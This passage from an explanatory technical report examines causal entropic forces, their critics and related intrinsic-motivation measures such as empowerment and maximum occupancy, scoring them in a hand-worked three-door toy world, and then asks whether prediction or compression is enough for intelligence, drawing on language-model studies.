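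A related shortcut, measuring the diversity of futures only by where they end, could still have produced their results. Suppose a system's distance from a balance point is multiplied by $a$ at each step, and noise with a variance of 1 is then added. Small deviations grow near an upright pole, so we might take $a = 2$. They shrink near a damped hanging pole, so we might take $a = 0.5$. The entropy of a two-step path is 4.09 bits in both cases, as Kappen's proof requires. But the variance of the final position is $a^2 + 1$, which is 5 for the upright pole and 1.25 for the hanging one, so the entropy of the final position is exactly 1 bit higher for the upright pole. A program that compared end points, or compared whole paths only coarsely, could therefore favour the upright position because of a real difference that the published formula leaves out. The article leaves the details of the calculation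 to its supplement.

The formula also fails in continuous time, because the entropy of a path falls without bound as the steps get shorter. There are more steps, and each has a narrower bell curve and therefore lower entropy, which can be negative for a continuous quantity. With a noise variance of 1 per second, a one-second path has about −127 bits of entropy when each step lasts a hundredth of a second and about −46,000 bits when each lasts a ten-thousandth.

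Kappen suggests replacing it with a *relative entropy*, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system that has the same noise but different laws of motion. In one dimension this equals

$$K(x_0) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^{T} \frac{u(t,x_t)^2}{\nu}\,dt\right],$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two laws of motion. Engineers know this quantity as a control cost, the price of steering a system away from what it would otherwise do, and doubling the push quadruples the price. It is finite and it does depend on the starting state, so Kappen thinks its gradient may be the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer found. However, they never specify a reference system, and the value of $K$ depends on which one we choose.

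### Attempts to check the simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote that they would make their simulation software available. In 2017 a programmer began an independent attempt to reproduce their simplest experiment, the particle in a box. The programmer reports that the project's code, which is listed on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, cannot reproduce the experiment reliably.

This is weak evidence against the article. The programmer admits that the code contains an error, since it moves the particle opposite to the expected direction. The code also steers the particle toward the place where a random walk is most likely to end, which the article's formula does not do.

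Other researchers have used the idea without testing the original four systems. *Entropically Driven Agents* cites work in which populations of agents that maximise their causal path entropy arrange themselves into spatial patterns. Such results show that a program can produce interesting behaviour from some estimate of path entropy, but not that the estimate matches the definition, which Kappen disputes.

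### A priority claim and a public critique

In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Enrique Canessa (2013) of the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste claims instead that he had already published Wissner-Gross and Freer's main relations in 2004, in a model of moving particles that form an elastic body. He sets the two groups of equations side by side, and they do look alike. Both include a force equal to temperature times the gradient of an entropy, and both end with an average of forces weighted by $-p\ln p$.

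Much of this resemblance would arise for any entropic force, because differentiating $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$ always gives $-\sum (\partial p_i/\partial x)\ln p_i$ when the probabilities sum to 1. Canessa sums over the states a system can be in, not over its future paths, which are the new part of Wissner-Gross and Freer's proposal. His claim also has no bearing on whether the force produces the behaviour attributed to it.

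The best-known criticism is a 2013 *New Yorker* review by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Causal Entropic Force!* (2014), a blog post, reproduces part of it under the title "A Grand Unified Theory of Everything". In that excerpt, Marcus and Davis begin with the particle in the box and the claim that the principle would be revolutionary for AI, then object that such one-size-fits-all solutions almost never work.

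They also complained that the physics was made up, since real particles do not behave this way. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), Ball defends the article by arguing that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule, and learn from the answer which features of a theory matter. Davis told him that the disagreement partly reflected their disciplines. A physicist may admire one short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence, while psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about parsimony.

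Ball at first protested against the review, but he became more sympathetic to it after watching the promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, which describes its software as an AI that "can reproduce complex human behaviors". He asked whether the software had made money trading stocks or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation. He still considered the article itself sober and interesting.

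Ball's defence fairly answers the charge of invented physics, but not Kappen's objection. A physicist may suppose any law, as long as the consequences follow from it. Kappen argues that none follow from this law when it is applied to these systems as written.

### Empowerment: counting only what the agent controls

Some related proposals keep the idea of open futures but measure them differently. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the oldest of these, *empowerment*, in 2005, eight years before causal entropic forces. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that the idea was to find what unites drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang and keeping a healthy blood sugar level. All of these drives give an agent more control over its surroundings.

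Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe. For a sequence of $n$ actions, starting from state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+n}; A \mid s), \qquad I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $A$ is the sequence of actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the observation that follows it. The mutual information $I$ is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, and the agent doesn't have to carry any of them out.

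Empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known, so an agent maximising it isn't drawn to noise. If gusts of wind are equally likely to drop an agent in any of eight cells, the outcome has 3 bits of entropy, but knowing the agent's actions doesn't reduce it, so empowerment is zero. An agent that can reach any of the eight cells at will has an empowerment of 3 bits. Salge and colleagues call causal entropic forcing "a very similar action principle", but one motivated by thermodynamics, whereas empowerment is motivated by evolution and psychology. In a block world inspired by Minecraft, their empowerment-driven agents dug and built differently depending on their bodies, and dealt with hazards.

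However, empowerment does not always produce a pull away from walls. In the five-cell row where blocked moves leave the walker in place, two steps can reach three different cells from any starting cell, so empowerment is 1.58 bits everywhere. The pull appears if the walker can also choose to stay put. Two steps then reach three cells from an end cell, four from the next and all five from the middle, so empowerment is 1.58, 2 and 2.32 bits respectively. The path entropy of a walker that picks among these three actions at random also rises, from 2.06 bits in an end cell to 2.95 in the next and 3.17 in the middle. Kappen's condition no longer holds, because staying put and bumping into the wall have the same result in an end cell, which gives the random step less entropy there.

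### Causal entropy with a kick

Polani later helped to show how closely the two ideas are related. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define a generalised empowerment:

$$\mathcal{C}(x_0) = \max_{p(a)} I\big(X_{T_a+\Delta T},\dots,X_{T_e};\; A_0,\dots,A_{T_a-1} \mid x_0\big).$$

The agent acts for $T_a$ steps, waits for $\Delta T$ steps, and then observes the system's states until step $T_e$. In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts up to the horizon and only the final state counts. If the agent instead acts once, at the start, and every later state counts, Tiomkin and colleagues call the measure a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. It measures how strongly that action affects the path that follows and ignores variation the agent cannot control.

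For small actions and small noise, they show that all these quantities depend on the system's sensitivity, meaning how much a slight push now changes its later states. In the example with $a = 2$, the effect of the first of two pushes has doubled by the end, whereas with $a = 0.5$ it has halved. The upright position of a pendulum is special because the system is sensitive there, so an agent can influence the future with very little effort.

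Tiomkin and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. The controller knew the equations of motion, looked half a second ahead and received no reward. It rocked the pendulum back and forth until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top, which took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 with kicked causal entropy. Tiny torques were then enough to hold it upright. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

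These results make the pole balancing reported in 2013 more believable. They do not fix the original formula, because Tiomkin and colleagues obtained them by replacing the entropy of paths with the agent's influence over those paths.

### Crowds that do not know which door is better

In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), Richard Mann and Roman Garnett apply causal entropy to groups and interpret it as an observer's ignorance. They assume that all available future paths are equally probable, so the probability of a choice is proportional to the number of paths that follow from it. Kappen's proof does not apply under this assumption, because the noise no longer determines how probable each path is.

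The walker's behaviour still depends on the rule for moves at the ends of the row. If the end cells allow only inward moves, three two-step paths start from the cell next to the end. Two of them begin toward the middle, so the walker goes that way two thirds of the time. If a blocked move instead leaves the walker in place, two of four paths begin toward the middle, so it goes each way equally often.

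In Mann and Garnett's simplest example, $N$ agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. Averaging over the two possibilities, the probability that $A$ agents choose the first door is

$$P(A) = \frac12 \binom{N}{A} \frac{4^{A} + 4^{N-A}}{5^{N}} .$$

With eight agents, all choose the same door in 16.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% if each chose by tossing a coin. The group tends to stay together even though no agent knows where the extra options are.

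A more general model, in which the number of options behind each door is random and neither door leads to a dead end, also yields a rule for individuals. If $A$ others have gone through the first door and $B$ through the second, the next agent chooses the first with probability $(A+1)/(A+B+2)$. If three have gone through the first door and one through the second, the probability is two thirds. Mann and Garnett note that this resembles Weber's law, by which the response to a stimulus depends on proportions, and they cite experiments on insects, fish and people that support such a rule. In other studies, responses were less proportional, which Mann and Garnett suggest could result from many small proportional decisions in a row.

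The same formula is Laplace's much older rule for predicting the next toss of a coin of unknown bias after $A$ heads and $B$ tails. The agents in the model stick together because they all face the same unknown odds, so each choice is evidence about the next. The model is therefore about prediction at least as much as about keeping options open. Mann and Garnett see no clear reason why an animal or a person should desire greater entropy over future paths. They attribute the entropy to uncertainty about which futures are possible and what the agents will do.

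### Occupying as many paths as possible

The *maximum occupancy principle* does give the agent such a desire. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should choose its policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right],$$

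starting from $s_0 = s$. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own actions are, and the second how uncertain their results are. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor.

The main change from causal path entropy is that the agent creates the randomness. With $\beta = 0$, external noise adds nothing to the entropy the agent maximises, which is limited by the number of actions open to it now and later. A dead agent has only one action, which is to stay dead, so its future entropy is zero. The agent therefore avoids death without a reward for surviving.

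In the row whose end cells allow only inward moves, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0$ steps from the second cell to the middle 65% of the time. If bumping into a wall still counts as an action, all cells are equally good and the agent moves at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues likewise say that their principle amounts to a random walk in open space. They regard internal states such as energy, and absorbing states such as starvation, as critical for interesting behaviour. This agrees with Kappen's point about absorbing walls, although here the designer openly decides what counts as the end of a future.

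Their simulations show how much behaviour such endings can produce. In a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner, the agent used one unit of energy per step. It stored enough energy to travel through all four rooms, but went almost straight to the food when its energy was about to run out. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, while a random walker starved before exploring much of the world.

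Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried a cart and pole, ending the run if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. An agent rewarded for staying alive and one that maximised empowerment both kept the pole nearly upright. The maximum-occupancy agent swung the pole continually from side to side, which they compare to dancing. So not every formula for open futures leads an agent to keep the pole upright. The upright position is the best one for reaching other positions, but an agent that maximises the variety of its actual behaviour has to leave it.

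A positive $\beta$ brings back some of the attraction to noise. In a version of the four rooms where actions in one room had random results, agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time in that room. Agents that gave more weight to the future avoided it because they could not reliably get food there.

Relative entropy avoids the infinities of continuous time, but the choice of reference can remove the preference for states with more options. If an agent's actions are scored against a reference policy that picks every available action equally often, the score subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions, so a state with nine actions and a state with one both have a maximum score of zero. The best policy is then the reference itself, and the agent walks at random even beside a deadly trap. Kappen's relative entropy has a similar minimum, which it reaches when the system does not depart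 from its reference.

The latest comparison, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), adds uncertainty about the world. It places an agent on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in opposite corners. The food comes and goes, and the agent can check a source only by visiting it. The maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two sources and explored when it had energy to spare. An agent that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one source, as did one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce their uncertainty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compare the agents partly by how rich and widespread their behaviour is, which favours a principle that maximises variety. An agent that stays beside a dependable food source scores poorly on that comparison, although it may live just as long.

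## One small world scored by each measure

This section uses a small world with three doors, invented for this report so that a reader can work out every measure by hand. An agent at a junction picks door A, B or C and takes three steps behind it. At each step it presses one of four buttons and then sees one of 16 symbols.

Behind door A, the agent always sees symbol 1. Door B leads to four rooms, which show symbols 1 to 4. Each button leads to a different room, so the agent can go to any room or stay where it is. Behind door C, a random generator picks the symbol, with all 16 equally likely. The buttons do nothing behind A or C. One of the doors hides a prize, which the agent receives as soon as it opens that door. The prize does not affect the symbols or buttons.

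### What a forecaster pays

Suppose the agent presses buttons at random while a forecaster that knows the rules behind each door, but cannot see which buttons are pressed, predicts the symbols. Behind A, the forecaster is certain of symbol 1 and has a log loss of 0 bits. Behind B, it gives each of four symbols a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits per step and 6 bits in total. Behind C, its loss is 4 bits per step and 12 bits in total. A guesser that gives all 16 symbols equal probability has a loss of 12 bits behind every door.

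Knowing the rules therefore saves 12 bits behind A, 6 behind B and nothing behind C, where there is no regularity. Moving the prize changes none of these numbers.

A forecaster that does not know which door the agent took has to infer it from the symbols, much as Solomonoff's predictor would. If it starts by giving each door a probability of one third, its loss is 1.56 bits behind A and averages 7.47 bits behind B and 13.49 behind C. On average, not knowing the door adds at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, to the loss. Behind C it does worse than the uniform guesser because it initially gave some probability to A and B.

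If the forecaster can see which buttons the agent presses, it needs 0 bits for B, because each button determines the next symbol. The 6 bits saved are the information that the agent's actions carry about what the agent will see.

### A chooser that avoids surprise

A forecaster needs a further rule to choose a door, such as going where the expected loss is lowest. *SMiRL* (2019) presents a learning method of this kind, in which agents minimise surprise and so settle into stable states. In the three-door world, an agent that only minimises its own surprise goes to A, regardless of where the prize is.

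This assumes that the agent presses buttons at random once it is inside. If it controls its moves, it can make B as predictable as A by pressing the same button every time. But A is still better if the buttons are at all unreliable. For example, if one press in ten leads to one of the other three rooms, the prediction loss from staying in one room behind B is 1.88 bits over three steps.

Sitting behind A takes no skill, but minimising surprise elsewhere can take a good deal. According to *SMiRL*, an agent in an unstable world has to take effective, coordinated actions to keep its surroundings predictable. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) recommends the method for environments with enough unexpected events, and adds it to an ordinary reward. Suppose our agent knows that a prize worth 1 is behind C and subtracts $\alpha$ for each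 expected bit of surprise. C is then worth $1 - 12\alpha$ and A is worth 0, so the agent chooses C only if $\alpha$ is below 1/12.

The choice of observations matters too, as *SMiRL* acknowledges. An agent that tracked only its own position would find C as unsurprising as A, because it stays still behind both.

Active inference measures surprise against the outcomes an agent prefers, which can lead it to a different door. In the version that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use, an action has a lower score, which is better, when its outcomes are more varied or more likely under the agent's preferences. For an agent that likes all 16 symbols equally, the score is 4 bits per step minus the entropy of the next symbol given the action. The total is 12 bits behind A or B and 0 behind C, so the agent picks C, the random door. If its preferences give symbol 1 a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest evenly,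 A scores 0.46 bits and C scores 8.36. The agent then avoids C, but is indifferent between A and staying in the first room behind B.

### Seeking surprise and seeking information

Some agents do the opposite and seek surprise. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes variants of AIXI that seek knowledge instead of an external reward. For an *entropy-seeking* agent, the value of an observation is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it, so the agent seeks a high log loss. It goes to C, where it can collect 12 bits on every visit. *AIXIjs* (2017) calls such agents "hooked on noise" because they would watch a detuned television forever.

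An *information-seeking* agent values only the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. Suppose the agent knows that A always shows the same symbol, but not which of the 16 it is. The first symbol behind A is then as surprising as the first behind C, at 4 bits each. But the agent learns which environment it is in from A's first symbol, and learns nothing about it from C's.

Over three steps, the entropy-seeker expects 4 bits from A and 12 from C, so it chooses C. The information-seeker expects 4 bits from A and none from C, so it chooses A. Both expect none from B, because the agent already knows what the buttons there do. After one visit to A, the information-seeker has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to prefer any door.

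The two agents differ because the probability an agent gives to an observation reflects both its own uncertainty and the noise in the world, and learning removes only the uncertainty. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent are asymptotically optimal, by their own standards, in all deterministic computable environments, which have no noise.

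### Which randomness counts toward path entropy

With random button presses, the causal path entropy behind the three doors is 0, 6 and 12 bits. These figures match the ideal forecaster's losses because its average loss equals the entropy. An agent that maximises path entropy therefore chooses door C, which the agent that minimises surprise would choose last.

This calculation treats the symbols as part of the system. Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula sums the probability of a system path over every path the environment might take. If the symbols belong to the environment instead, the sum removes them and leaves only the agent's position. The agent never moves behind A or C, so the path entropies for A, B and C become 0, 6 and 0 bits, and the agent chooses B.

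| Paths through | Entropy, symbols in the system | Entropy, symbols in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| C | 12 bits | 0 bits |

Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula works with either division and does not determine which to use. In their simulations, the discs were part of the system and the heat reservoir was the environment. The symbols behind C could be compared to the discs, because the agent can see them, or to the reservoir, because they are pure noise.

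Noise assigned to the environment can still count toward the total. If a random wind behind C blew the agent among 16 cells, the agent's position would have 12 bits of path entropy, and the agent would choose C under either division. Summing over the environment's paths removes the wind from the description but leaves its effect on the agent.

The maximum occupancy principle makes this choice explicit by giving actions a weight $\alpha$ and their results a separate weight $\beta$. If the four buttons count as four actions behind every door, the actions contribute $6\alpha$ whichever door the agent picks, and C's symbols add $12\beta$. The agent is then indifferent between the doors if $\beta = 0$ and prefers C if $\beta$ is positive. If buttons that do nothing count as a single action, B is worth $6\alpha$ and C is worth $12\beta$, so the agent prefers C only when $\beta$ is more than half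 of $\alpha$.

In an experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a positive $\beta$ led an agent to behave in a way they call a basic form of altruism. The agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta = 0$, it left the fence open about half the time. With $\beta = \alpha$, it left the fence open almost always, giving up some of its own use of the lever so that the pet could roam. But the pet's wandering enters the formula in the same way as C's symbols, so the same agent would also choose C, where its actions achieve nothing.

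### Variety and control

Empowerment subtracts the noise. Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that empowerment combines the variety of the outcomes with the agent's control over them. The calculation for the last of the three symbols behind each door is as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the last symbol | 0 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
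| Entropy left once the actions are known | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

A scores zero because it offers no variety, and C scores zero because it offers no control. The agent goes to B and has no preference between A and C, even though they would look different from inside. If all three symbols count, B's empowerment is 6 bits, which is also how much the forecaster saved by seeing the buttons. The "kicked" causal entropy of Tiomkin and colleagues gives B 2 bits if the agent presses one button and then stays in that room.

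A negative $\beta$ in the maximum occupancy principle is a rougher way to penalise noise, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest it as an approximation to empowerment. In this world, it ranks C last, but A and B tie if the buttons that do nothing still count as actions.

Kiefer notes that seeking varied observations, as empowerment does, seems to conflict with keeping observations unsurprising, as active inference does. Behind B, an agent can do both, because it has many options open and knows exactly what will happen when it takes one. An observer who cannot see the buttons is surprised by 2 bits at every step, but the agent knows which button it has pressed and is never surprised.

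### Looking for the prize

Υ requires several worlds, so let the prize be behind A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. Suppose the shortest programs for these worlds are one, two and three bits long, which gives the worlds weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These weights are toy values, because real programs would be much longer and the full measure includes infinitely many other environments.

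The game restarts after each round, but the prize stays behind the same door until the agent wins it. The prize is worth 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The agent can win it only once, so the total reward never exceeds the cap of 1. Legg and Hutter use similar halving rewards in their example games.

An agent that always chooses A wins the full prize in the first world and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.5. Always choosing B scores 0.25, and always choosing C scores 0.125. An agent that tries A, then B, then C scores

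$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac18 \times \tfrac14 = 0.656 .$$

This is the best possible score, because the agent checks the most likely places while the prize is worth most. Trying the doors in the opposite order scores 0.375. An agent told where the prize was in each world could score at most 0.875, the sum of the three weights.

An agent that picks a door at random each round has a one-third chance of winning in the first round, a two-ninths chance in the second, and so on. Its expected prize is 0.5 in every world, which gives it a score of 0.438. A random agent comes last in Legg and Hutter's ranking, but here it beats two agents that stick to one door, because it will eventually open the right one.

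We can score the earlier rules for choosing a door by the same standard. None of them takes the prize into account, so each keeps choosing the same door.

| Rule | Door chosen | Υ in the toy worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Try the doors in order of weight | A, then B, then C | 0.656 |
| Minimise surprise | A | 0.500 |
| Choose at random each round | Any | 0.438 |
| Maximise empowerment | B | 0.250 |
| Maximise path entropy, symbols in the environment | B | 0.250 |
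| Maximise path entropy, symbols in the system | C | 0.125 |

The agent that minimises surprise comes second only because the place most likely to hold the prize happens to be the quietest. The top-ranked agent tries A first for a different reason, and it leaves after one round if the prize isn't there.

### Moving the prize and lengthening the horizon

Suppose a different reference machine gives the world with the prize behind C a weight of 1/2 and the one with the prize behind A a weight of 1/8. The agents that stick to one door now rank in the opposite order under Υ. The agent that minimises surprise falls to 0.125, and the one that maximises path entropy with the symbols in the system rises to 0.5. The best plan becomes C, then B, then A, which again scores 0.656, and the random agent still scores 0.438. Every agent that follows a rule about bits still chooses the same door, because nothing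 behind the doors has changed.

With the original weights, the Υ ranking also depends on how fast the prize loses value, because an agent that looks behind the wrong door first loses less when the prize shrinks slowly. The random agent overtakes the one that always chooses A if the prize keeps more than 62.5% of its value each round. At 90%, the random agent scores 0.729, while the other still scores 0.5.

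In the world as it stands, taking more steps behind the doors doesn't change any of the rankings. When the system includes the symbols, path entropy over $\tau$ steps is 0, $2\tau$ and $4\tau$ bits, so the gaps grow. B's empowerment over the last room remains 2 bits, because the agent can reach any of the four rooms in a single step.

The horizon matters if a door leads somewhere new. Suppose A leads into a tunnel that shows symbol 1 for three steps, as before. From the fourth step on, the agent can use 16 buttons to move freely among 16 rooms with different symbols. If C's symbols count as environment noise, C stays at zero and the other two doors compare as follows.

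| Steps counted | Path entropy, A | Path entropy, B | Empowerment, A | Empowerment, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 4 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| 6 | 12 bits | 12 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| 7 | 16 bits | 14 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |

The agent that maximises empowerment switches from B to A at a horizon of four steps, because it considers only where it can end up. The agent that maximises path entropy switches at seven, because A first has to make up for the variety lost in the tunnel. The agent that minimises surprise and moves at random also switches at seven, but from A to B. If C's symbols count as part of the system, however, A never has the highest path entropy. The noise behind C produces 4 bits at every step from the start, so A stays 12 bits behind C at any horizon longer than three steps.

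## Whether predicting well is enough for acting well

The forecaster in the three-door world could not pick a door until it had a rule for choosing. In Hutter's compression thesis, such a rule is the easy part of intelligence, and predicting the world well is most of what intelligence requires. Under the Legg-Hutter definition, knowledge that an agent never uses for a purpose does not add to its intelligence. Both views are consistent with an agent needing both prediction and a rule for choosing, and Hutter names universal learning and stochastic planning as the two key elements of AIXI. They differ on how much intelligence planning takes once the predictions are right.

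### Is planning only search?

The case for prediction rests on Bellman's equation, a standard result in decision theory. Suppose an agent knows the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a,s')$ for getting there. The most it can expect to earn in $k$ more steps is

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{k-1}(s')\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

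The agent works backward from the last step and takes whichever action gives the highest expected total reward. Hutter writes that this formally solves the problem of rational action for an agent that knows the true probabilities. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, each step back takes only 2,000 multiplications. The agent can use the same equation in every world but has to learn the probabilities afresh. Planning then looks like routine search, and Legg and Hutter remark that even chess largely reduces to brute-force search.

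But chess also gives a good reason to doubt that predicting well is enough for acting well. Its rules are a short and perfect model of the game. A beginner who has read them can work out the board position after any given series of moves as accurately as a grandmaster can, but the grandmaster chooses better moves.

Search also quickly becomes impossible. If 100 on-off switches describe the state of a world, it has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ states, and a computer that evaluated a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years for one step of Bellman's equation. Many large problems have shortcuts, but some have no known shortcut. For example, a lock might open only when someone types in the two prime factors of a certain 600-digit number. A simple program can multiply any two numbers to predict whether they will open the lock, but no existing computer can find the right pair.

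A defender of prediction can answer that judging a chess position is itself a prediction about who will win. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems based on algorithmic information theory, also links prediction to planning. However, predicting the result of best play requires working out what best play is, so the forecaster still has to do the search. Hutter's argument holds for an agent with unlimited computing power, but for real machines, whether prediction or planning is harder depends on the task.

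Exploration is another difficulty, because log loss gives little weight to facts that rarely matter in the data, even if an agent could use them all the time. Suppose a machine has four buttons and gives a prize for one particular sequence of ten presses, out of 1,048,576 possible sequences. Two forecasters watch someone press buttons at random. The first knows the winning sequence and always predicts the prize correctly. The second knows only how often prizes occur, but its log loss is only about 21 bits over a million rounds, so the two score almost equally well. If they press the buttons themselves, the first wins every round and the second wins about once in a million rounds.

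Someone also has to discover the sequence, which takes about a million rounds of random play on average. AIXI's formula accounts for the value of such discoveries, but it does so by comparing policies, which is planning.

Prediction can supply actions directly if the data record what capable people did. A program that predicts grandmasters' moves well can play chess by making the moves it predicts. If it were trained on beginners' games instead, it would play more like a beginner as its predictions improved. Language models test this approach on a large scale, because their developers first train them to predict text that people wrote for many purposes.

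### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss, Hutter and colleagues combined language models with arithmetic coding and measured how far they could compress three one-gigabyte files. One was enwik9, the Wikipedia file from the Hutter Prize. The others contained greyscale patches of photographs and recordings of people reading aloud. The models compressed the files in pieces of 2,048 bytes, without access to earlier pieces, while the ordinary compressors in this table could use the whole file.

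| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

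The percentages give the compressed size as a share of the original. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.

Chinchilla's result on text is hard to interpret because its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have seen some of the file before. Its results on images and speech are more informative. Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images better than PNG and audio better than FLAC by picking up patterns within each piece, without changing its weights. The small Transformer, which Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the image and speech files.

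Counting the model's size reverses the ranking. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 GB at two bytes each, so it would need to compress about 580 GB of text before its savings over gzip made up for its own size. Delétang and colleagues could have avoided counting the parameters by training the model during compression, as nncp does, but this would have taken a great deal of computation.

"Language Modeling Is Compression" notes that a good compression rate doesn't guarantee good output when a model generates text or images. Small errors accumulate because each prediction builds on earlier ones. When Chinchilla completed the right half of photographs row by row, its continuations looked plausible at first and then got worse. An agent that plans many steps ahead with a learned model faces the same problem.

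### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also answer questions better. They compared 31 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of matching text (web pages, Python code or mathematics papers), using the newest they could find to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They did not count the models' sizes when measuring compression.

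Models that needed fewer bits per character had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line fitted to the results predicted the average scores with an error of about 3 percentage points. The correlation was about −0.95 within each area, and it held for models with quite different designs.

The compressed text has to match the task for the correlation to be strong. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics result because these had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training. All three scored higher than their compression would predict.

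This is good evidence that better text prediction correlates with broader ability, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, because larger models with more training data tend to improve at both. Some of the benchmarks also come close to measuring prediction directly. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Huang and colleagues took a model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability. They cite the Legg-Hutter definition to justify using average benchmark scores, but each benchmark item is a single question, so the model never has to act, see what happens and change its plan, as an agent benchmark would require.

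Log loss and accuracy can differ even on single questions. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) points out that accuracy depends only on how a model ranks the possible answers, while perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. ("Compression" here means shrinking a model to save computing power, not compressing text.) Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. If shrinking the model divides both by ten, it still chooses correctly, but its log loss on the right answer rises by 3.3 bits. The paper reports correlations between perplexity and accuracy ranging from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

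### After reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have been trained just to predict text. In post-training, developers fine-tune a base model on example answers and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Post-training gives the model something closer to a goal.

Post-training also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured 56 open models by the bits they save relative to the computing they use. Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, scored 0.17628 before post-training and 0.15995 after it. Their formula implies that its log loss rose from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Yuan and colleagues attribute the largest drops in score to advanced reinforcement learning, although their comparison does not separate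 its effect from that of fine-tuning on examples.

They also note that post-training improves performance on other tasks. If we ranked the two versions of such a model by how well they predict plain text, we would therefore put the less useful one first.

*EvoLM* (2025) finds that, among variants of post-trained models, correlations between perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on several tasks are close to zero. Scores from a separate model that judges answers predict accuracy much better. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) tests two ways of adding information about words to the training text, and finds correlations of 0.38 and 0.30 between improvement in perplexity and improvement in accuracy. Only the higher one is statistically significant at the 5% level. Some models became more accurate with little or no improvement in perplexity, while others improved in perplexity with little or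 no gain in accuracy.

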